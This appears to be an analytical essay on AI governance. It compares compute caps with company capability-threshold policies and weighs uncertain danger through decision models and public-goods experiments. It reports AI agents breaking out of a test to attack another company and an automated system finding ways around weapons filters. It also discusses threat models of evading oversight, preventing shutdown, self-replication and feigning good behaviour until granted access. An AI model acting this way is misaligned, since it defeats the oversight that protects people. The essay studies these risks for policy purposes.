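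Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than the result of an inevitable drift. But a developer who keeps the approval button may lose customers to competitors who remove theirs, and a user can sometimes remove it without the developer's help. Laws can change the financial incentives. If strict liability made each unapproved action expensive enough, the 100 minutes of approvals would be cheaper.

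It may also be hard to keep a powerful tool from becoming part of an agent. A Scientist AI would be a predictor that only answers questions, but someone could write a short program that asks it which of 100 actions is most likely to make money, carries out the best one, reports the result and asks again. Together, the program and the predictor would be an agent. LawZero counts affordances, the actions available to a system, as one of three pillars of agency, and the program would supply them. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor in an agentic system. Keeping the predictor away from such programs would require control over who can use it and for what.

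Aguirre accepts that an extremely general and capable AI may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning ahead, or making question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Both would also make the systems less useful to honest users. Since he counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so, very few systems may qualify as general, highly capable and passive. In that case, his scheme is stricter than it first appears, and many of the tools it allows are narrow or less capable.

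### General systems made of narrow parts

Von Wendt proposes keeping AI narrow, like AlphaFold. A program that far surpasses human experts on proteins doesn't need to control a power station and lacks the knowledge to do so. Aguirre agrees that such tools could provide most of what people want from AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, he argues that biologists and doctors with powerful tools could speed up medicine without a data center full of genius-level AIs. He concedes that some cures would take longer and that this is a real drawback.

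A narrow system can still be dangerous, as von Wendt's own example of the superhuman persuader shows. He also lists the risk that people could combine narrow systems into a general one. One program might plan, another write code and a third persuade, while a fourth passes messages between them. Each program could pass an inspection that the combined system would fail, just as the two agents could leak a password only by working together.

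Aguirre would accept such combinations if people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. He would have the parts communicate in a form that people can follow, even if another form is more efficient. People would make the important decisions, and wherever the system acted alone, its designers would have to state the probability of failure and justify the figure. He notes that this takes more engineering than training one huge network, and thinks a compute cap would help by making the huge network illegal.

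The two compute schemes treat combined models differently. Aguirre counts the training compute of every network that contributes to an output. If a company combined 20 models that each took 10^26 operations to train, the total would be 2 × 10^27, twice his cap. In later stages of his plan, each output would carry a cryptographic record of the compute behind it, so an inspector could add up the total even if the models came from 20 different companies. Scher and colleagues apply their threshold to each training run. Twenty runs of 5 × 10^23 operations would each be legal with approval, although together they would use ten times the amount at which the ban starts. Inspectors could refuse approval, but only if they knew what the developer planned to do with the finished models.

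## Schemes that permit until danger is shown

A permissive scheme lets developers keep building more capable AI until somebody finds a dangerous ability, or can no longer rule one out. Developers usually promise that if a model can do a named dangerous thing, they will put named safeguards in place before going further. A company might promise not to sell access to a model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon until the company had filters to block such requests and enough security to stop thieves copying the weights. Meanwhile, it could keep training larger models. Under Scher and colleagues' cap, by contrast, training a model with 10^25 operations would be illegal however harmless the result.

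People who developed the idea with METR in 2023 hoped that such promises would also lead companies to prepare. A company that can't release its next model until the filters work has a commercial reason to start building them early.

The best-known schemes of this kind are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a similar *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. The European Union's AI Act is a law, but it also permits AI development and adds duties at a threshold. The table gives the three companies' thresholds for AI that does AI research.

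| Scheme | Variable | Where the line is | What a crossing triggers | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability | High: a skilled engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Capability, or the pace of AI progress | Replacing all its researchers and research engineers, or doubling the pace | Security research, monitoring, alignment tests and outside review | The chief executive and a safety officer propose changes; the board approves them |
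| Google DeepMind | Capability | Speeding up AI progress substantially, or automating any research team's work | Stronger security and limits on deployment | Google DeepMind |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Capability, the source of the threat and the setting | Yellow: early warning. Red: intolerable risk | Yellow: restricted use. Red: suspension | The two organisations |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The European Commission |

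### Lines for AI research and autonomy

OpenAI sets High and Critical levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not release a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can do AI research without people. The sign of this would be either a "superhuman research-scientist" agent or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months. The second sign is easier to recognise, but it would appear only after the rapid progress had happened.

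The abilities closest to a loss of control have no such levels. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 revision put autonomous replication and bypassing safety mechanisms among its "research categories", for which the company is still working out the threats and how to test for them. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) also lists preventing shutdown. A model that learned to copy itself between servers would therefore trigger safeguards only if it also reached a level set for one of the three main categories, most likely cybersecurity.

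Anthropic has two tests for its AI research threshold. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The normal rate is the fastest Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

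Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally triple both their training compute and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined gain is worth a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the rate would then mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because research can speed up by less than the researchers do.

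A separate Anthropic threshold for autonomy covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The threshold therefore depends on both how much freedom people give a system and how well the system can use it. The same model could meet it inside an AI company, where the model might tamper with the training of its successor, but not in a shop's customer service department.

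Google DeepMind calls its lines critical capability levels. At one of these levels, a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Of the three companies' lines, this is probably the closest to the control boundary.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI divide AI systems into three zones. Developers can deploy a system in the green zone with ordinary monitoring. In the yellow zone, which starts at an early-warning line, they should strengthen safeguards and restrict who can use the system. In the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both. OpenAI also calls for a halt at its Critical level, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards.

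In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that none of the models it tested was in the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and strategic deception, though some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out yellow for most of them in biology and chemistry.

These results are now a poor guide to the zones of leading models. Air and colleagues found that newer models are much better at copying themselves.

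### When nobody can rule out a capability

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule that out. A permissive scheme that works this way becomes more precautionary near the danger threshold, because doubt is enough to trigger a restriction.

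OpenAI faced a similar decision about hacking in summer 2026. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, although OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain much more about how the threshold worked. The article also suggested that Critical might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

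On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, calls the evidence preliminary and says that this evidence and the July attack had made stronger safeguards throughout training more urgent. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers as GPT-6 Astra. The generally available version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities.

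OpenAI therefore went from its first public doubt to a restricted release in 27 days. A supporter of permissive schemes could count this as a success, because the company identified a danger and withheld the dangerous part while the public benefited from the rest. But OpenAI had decided for itself which safeguards were enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on a web forum, had pointed out that the 2025 version did not yet specify the response to Critical. A later essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticized the framework for still not defining safeguards that "meet the critical standard".

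### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the policy's thresholds or had the safeguards required for the threshold it had crossed.

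Version 3.0 replaced this with a plan for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. At the AI research threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use AI to cause a catastrophe. It does not commit to meeting that standard alone. It promises to delay development until it has a strong safety argument only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. A clarification in April 2026 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

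Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence others. Suppose one company's models have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and another's have an independent 5 per cent chance, which makes the combined chance about 6 per cent. If the first company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the second company's risk above about 6 per cent, for instance because that company has fewer safety methods to copy.

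Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how such influence might work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws other companies into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety, and that its best safety practices are still far from adequate. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

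### A threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research was hard to apply. In February 2026, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold.

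The new test, double the rate of progress, is easier to express as a number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. A month earlier, the company had put the speed-up at less than two times in its public risk report. In the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

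METR saw the private version. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the earlier example, that would be a 76-fold yearly increase instead of the 81-fold increase at the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

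During an 11-week investigation, METR also made its own estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The threshold of two is well inside the interval, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from the same report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

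Anthropic reached the same conclusion a few days later, though for a different reason. On 9 November it reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

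Forecasts allow earlier action, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the company has not named the future models it has in mind or said how much acceleration it expects from them.

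Crossing the line commits Anthropic to recording all critical work on AI development and using AI to search the records for threats from employees or AI systems. Anthropic must also carry out ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and get at least one outside review of its risk report. Some of this work was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October an automated system had matched or beaten its outside bug hunters at finding ways around the company's biological weapons filters.

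None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow down, but on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company also postponed training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and he still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic's executives can decide when to end it.

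### Duties set by law

Like the compute caps, the EU AI Act sets a compute threshold, but it lets developers exceed the threshold if they meet extra duties. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A regulator can therefore use compute to decide which models to examine without treating it as a measure of how dangerous they are.

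California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with large revenues. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents. Developers choose most of the thresholds themselves, but the state can penalise them for breaking their own published rules.

This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its voluntary policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this framework is weaker and has no binding rules for AI used inside the company. OpenAI also has a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for loss of control.

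In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but their commitments are not legally binding. Amodei welcomed the accord because it encourages steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

In November he proposed a law that goes much further. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training as well as release. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI. The scheme would permit AI development until danger is shown, with regulators judging the danger, but the speed limit would work more like a precautionary cap.

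### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for permitting AI until danger is shown is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work. Likewise, developers have to turn a new AI method into a product, and organisations then have to learn to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which would give people time to notice and correct problems.

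Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between an AI's abilities and its power. However capable a system is, it can run a power station only if somebody connects it to one, and people normally want evidence from less important work first. They apply this to the old thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world to get more metal. They argue that a system with so little common sense would have failed at much simpler jobs, so nobody would have trusted it with anything that important.

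Safety would then depend largely on how people deploy AI. Engineers can give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that cut it off when it behaves strangely. These measures don't require anyone to know where the control boundary is or to make the AI's goals perfect. This is an advantage over compute caps and capability thresholds, which depend on setting the limit correctly.

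Narayanan and Kapoor combine this approach with resilience, the ability of society to absorb harm and recover. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can scan for suspicious links and senders. This scanning works whichever model the fraudster used. Restricting AI to a few companies could weaken these defences by keeping good tools from defenders. It would also concentrate power and create single points of failure.

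Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI research. An AI company can start using a new model the day it finishes training, because it has no customers to persuade and few outside rules to follow. The July attack also happened during a test, before any decision to deploy the agents. Supporters of the argument could call this a familiar security failure, in which the agents had too many permissions. But the same objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of earning trust through less important work, since an AI that wanted more access would have a reason to behave well until it got it.

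Some evidence also supports their view that people and organisations slow things down. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress was only about twice as fast. The comparison is loose, because the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls about the newest model, while the progress figure covers a year. METR also found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. The Internet Governance Project (2026) is more sceptical and has published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI.

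### Companies as judges of their own models

Toh and Jain compare three ways to decide which rules apply to a system. Developers can decide for themselves, which is quick, but nobody checks their decisions. The law can set thresholds, which carry authority but are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which independent bodies certify systems against published tests.

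At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must approve the assessment only if a major part of its argument is that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, a group of the company's leaders recommends the safeguards. The essay on OpenAI's self-improvement line notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, but none tested it for self-improvement. It argues that a company whose income depends on continuing should not certify that it is safe to continue.

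METR's investigation is a partial answer, because outsiders with access to private data publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how close it was to the line. But readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expected dangerous results of this sort to be "hard to keep hidden", as Gardels reports in *When To Stop AI*.

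Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. But he said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would increase the danger by showing competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a regulator with a duty of secrecy.

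Companies can also change a risk threshold as they approach it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

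In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI would cross its research threshold by doubling the rate of progress, not by doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. The wording mattered because engineers were soon reporting productivity gains of four times or more. If the threshold had been doubled productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it months before November. Anthropic says that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, and a threshold based on the rate of progress does fit better with a concern about runaway progress.

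*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. The effect of those decisions would depend largely on what the law let the third parties do. Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would make it extremely difficult for the government to block a dangerous model and would override significant parts of state law. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's November essay presents its proposals as a minimum and opposes broadly overriding state laws.

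## How the two kinds of scheme weigh an unknown danger

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to let developers continue, because the results don't settle where danger begins. While that is in doubt, a precautionary scheme generally holds developers back and a permissive one lets them carry on. Which rule is better depends on how much people would lose by stopping too early or too late, whether they would notice in time that the control boundary had been crossed, and whether they could reverse the crossing.

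### The burden of proof

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments and saying that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) think that with hindsight this was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack by OpenAI's agents. Even without that attack, a few safe years would be weak evidence against the letter. If each of five generations of models had carried a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, there would have been about a 90 per cent chance of getting through all five without one.

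How much proof to demand depends on the stakes. Suppose a system does good worth B if it is safe and harm worth H if it is dangerous, and the probability that it is dangerous is p. Releasing it is worthwhile on average only if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, so p must be below B/(B + H). That threshold is 50 per cent if the harm would be as large as the benefit, and 1 per cent if the harm would be 99 times as large. Two people who both put p at 5 per cent can therefore disagree about release because they weigh the harm and benefit differently, even if they agree that nobody has shown the system to be either safe or dangerous.

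This formula leaves out who has to collect the evidence. Developers have the models, staff and money, which is a good reason to put the burden on them. But the justified probability of failure that Aguirre demands in *Engineering the future* can be so hard to provide that the demand amounts to a ban. To be 95 per cent confident that an off-switch fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a developer would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row, and the result would apply only to conditions like those tested. Putting the burden on regulators risks allowing a dangerous system to keep running, because they may not get the clearest proof that it can escape control until it has escaped.

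### An illustration with made-up numbers

In this illustrative model, which uses arbitrary units, a danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere in an unexplored stretch of capability. Developers enter a share s of the stretch, from 0 to 1, so the chance that they pass the danger point is also s. If passing it does harm L, the expected loss is L × s. The benefit is 60 × √s, so the early steps bring the most, and entering the first quarter of the stretch gives half of the total benefit.

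Developers should go further as long as another small step adds more benefit than expected loss. When they have covered a share s of the stretch, the benefit is growing at a rate of 30/√s and the expected loss at a rate of L. These rates are equal when √s = 30/L, so the best share is (30/L)², or the whole stretch if L is 30 or less.

At L = 60, it is best to enter a quarter of the stretch, for a benefit of 30 and an expected loss of 15. If the harm is five times as bad, at L = 300, the best share is 25 times smaller, at one hundredth, for a benefit of 6 and an expected loss of 3.

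Now suppose people catch a fraction d of crossings before harm occurs. The loss L then becomes L × (1 − d). The table shows the effect when L is 300.

| Crossings caught in time | Loss after detection | Best share to enter | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| 50% | 150 | 4% | 6 |
| 80% | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| 90% | 30 | 100% | 30 |

Someone who expects to catch no crossings would stop after 1 per cent of the stretch, while someone who expects to catch 90 per cent of them would enter all of it. The two may agree about how bad a crossing would be and where it might happen, and differ only about how likely they are to detect one. Much of the dispute between supporters of compute caps and supporters of capability thresholds seems to be a disagreement about detection.

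Overestimating detection does more harm than underestimating it. If people enter the whole stretch expecting to catch 90 per cent of crossings but catch none, the result is 60 − 300, or −240. If they stop at 1 per cent of the stretch when they could have caught 90 per cent of crossings, they get 5.7 instead of 30. Anyone unsure should therefore lean towards caution. If there is an even chance of catching 90 per cent and of catching none, it is best to enter about 3 per cent of the stretch. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure of the higher detection rate should enter only about 28 per cent.

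L is also smaller if people can reverse a crossing. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that computer programs can learn by trial and error only on the assumption that no mistake is irreparable, and explores letting the program ask a supervisor for help instead. A permissive scheme is also a kind of trial and error, so people must be able to undo mistakes or catch them early.

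The illustration leaves out several important complications. If the loss has no limit, the best share is zero unless people are certain to catch every crossing. Some people think of extinction this way, but taken strictly, this view would forbid anything with the slightest chance of causing extinction, possibly including a halt to AI, since AI might have prevented some other disaster. The model also treats detection as equally likely for every crossing, but failures may be correlated, since a system that can evade its operators may also be able to evade their tests. Finally, the model has a single decision-maker choosing s, with no rivals.

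Developers also choose s just once, without learning as they go. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) studies someone using up a natural resource that will collapse below an unknown level. Each new low risks a collapse, but if none follows, the user learns that the tipping point is lower still. Staying above the previous low is safe, but the user learns nothing from it. If developers in the illustration learned this way, entering a fifth of the stretch safely would tell them that the danger point is in the other four-fifths, and the chance that it lies in the next hundredth would rise from 1 to 1.25 per cent. Safe experience is a reason to speed up only if it makes people better at detection, or more confident that the stretch contains no danger point.

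### The argument that waiting is cheap

Aguirre thinks that waiting is much less costly than rushing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI tools that stay within his limits can provide most of what people want from AI.
2. If some benefits require AGI, people can collect them later, once they can guarantee that it is safe.
3. Almost everyone will still be able to enjoy those benefits.
4. Building AGI too early could be a disaster for everyone, with no second attempt.
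5. People should therefore wait.

The argument also assumes that, while people wait, they will learn how to make AGI safe and nobody else will build it.

One objection to the claim that almost everyone will still benefit is that 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Aguirre concedes that cures would come more slowly, and Bostrom thinks the harm from this delay is large enough to justify considerable risk. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per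 cent.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, whereas Aguirre proposes launching later. Bostrom therefore also works out how long to wait. With 40 years of life expectancy, a person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying in each year of delay. If the risk from a launch is 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if safety research brings the risk below about 18 per cent. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is less than ten years. Launching early makes more sense if safety research progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough.

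These results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives, launching now would be better than never launching only if the risk were below 33 per cent. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people alive today. He showed in 2003 that, for someone who gives weight to all future generations, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

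Averages also hide a conflict of interest, because old and ill people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy ones. But not all older people favor speeding up. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *full speed ahead*, he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Less cautious rivals are another problem for Aguirre's argument. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that compete to develop AI. In its model, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race at full speed. If only the leader pauses for a year and continues its safety research, the probability falls to 29 per cent, but the leader can't pause for longer without being overtaken. If both pause for a year, the probability is only slightly lower, at 27 per cent, but together they can pause for longer.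 The probability falls to 7 per cent after two years and 2.3 per cent after three.

The low figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once one country has got through it. If each country must get through it separately, a two-year joint pause leaves the probability at 79 per cent. The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how much the value of waiting can depend on what happens afterwards.

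Rivals may also disagree about how much risk is worth taking. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. Sharing safety techniques could then backfire, because somebody who was waiting for the risk to fall might decide to launch an AGI.

Finally, waiting achieves little if people can learn about a danger only by building the thing that causes it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier model, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), assumes that people learn only as the technology advances. But Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety even before AGI exists, then very rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, and fast progress for about another year. He would therefore often favor developing AGI quickly and then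 pausing before deploying it widely.

Bostrom would let test results decide how long that pause lasts. In his model, a system with a 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe passes each test 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent. A few tests can hardly distinguish these two, though they can identify a system that is almost certain to be disastrous. Launching early when the tests go well and late when they go badly still works better on average than fixing the date in advance.

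A supporter of Aguirre could reply that this pause comes too late. Researchers can study AGI for a year only if they can control it for that long. If the control boundary lies below AGI, they will have crossed it before the pause begins.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model includes both kinds of learning. Scaling up a technology teaches people about it but may do irreversible harm, while waiting at the same scale is safer but delays the benefits. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best worst-case guarantee in this situation comes from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far developers can scale up in each period, which changes as the regulator learns more. For example, a regulator might let developers triple their training compute each year while tests are reassuring, and allow no increase after a worrying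 result.

This is an attractive compromise between forbidding and permitting, but Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that the proof doesn't show where the limit should be. The proof also assumes that harm rises smoothly with scale, which would not be true at a sharp control boundary.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

If several developers have to hold back together, it matters how people behave when they share a danger but don't know where it starts. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), with 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, and each one earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15.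 Before buying, players announced how many chips they would buy, but they didn't have to keep their word.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, which would cost each member €6 if they split the cost equally. Others knew only a range centred on 150, from which a computer picked the threshold at random after they had bought their chips.

In theory, the width of the range should make a great difference. Suppose it is 20 chips wide and the group has bought enough to be somewhere inside it. Another €1 chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20, which is worth €0.75 to the buyer. The chip also earns the buyer €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. A selfish player won't buy it, even though the lower risk is worth €7.50 to the group. If the range is only 10 chips wide, the lower risk is worth €1.50 to the buyer, which is more than the chip's net cost. The break-even width is 15/0.95,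 or about 15.8 chips.

*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes this as a coordination game reverting to a prisoner's dilemma when the threshold is too uncertain. Each player in a coordination game gains by cooperating if enough others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by holding back, even though everyone would be better off if all cooperated.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had promised |
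|---|---|---|
| 150, known in advance | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

Cooperation broke down as the range widened from 10 to 20 chips, as the theory predicts. Even the six groups that weren't certain to avoid catastrophe with the narrower range had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so, but every group failed with the wider one. Promises also became less reliable as the range widened. Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect.

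The players at least knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. In another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities. AI developers are closer to this position, since nobody has a well-founded probability distribution for the control boundary. Groups in the experiment did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

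A warning partway through about where the threshold lies can help if it is precise enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave each player $40 and had groups of six contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund ended up below the threshold, players lost 90 per cent of what they had left. The threshold was either $120 or a random amount from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of the groups with a random threshold unexpectedly learned that it lay in a narrower range.

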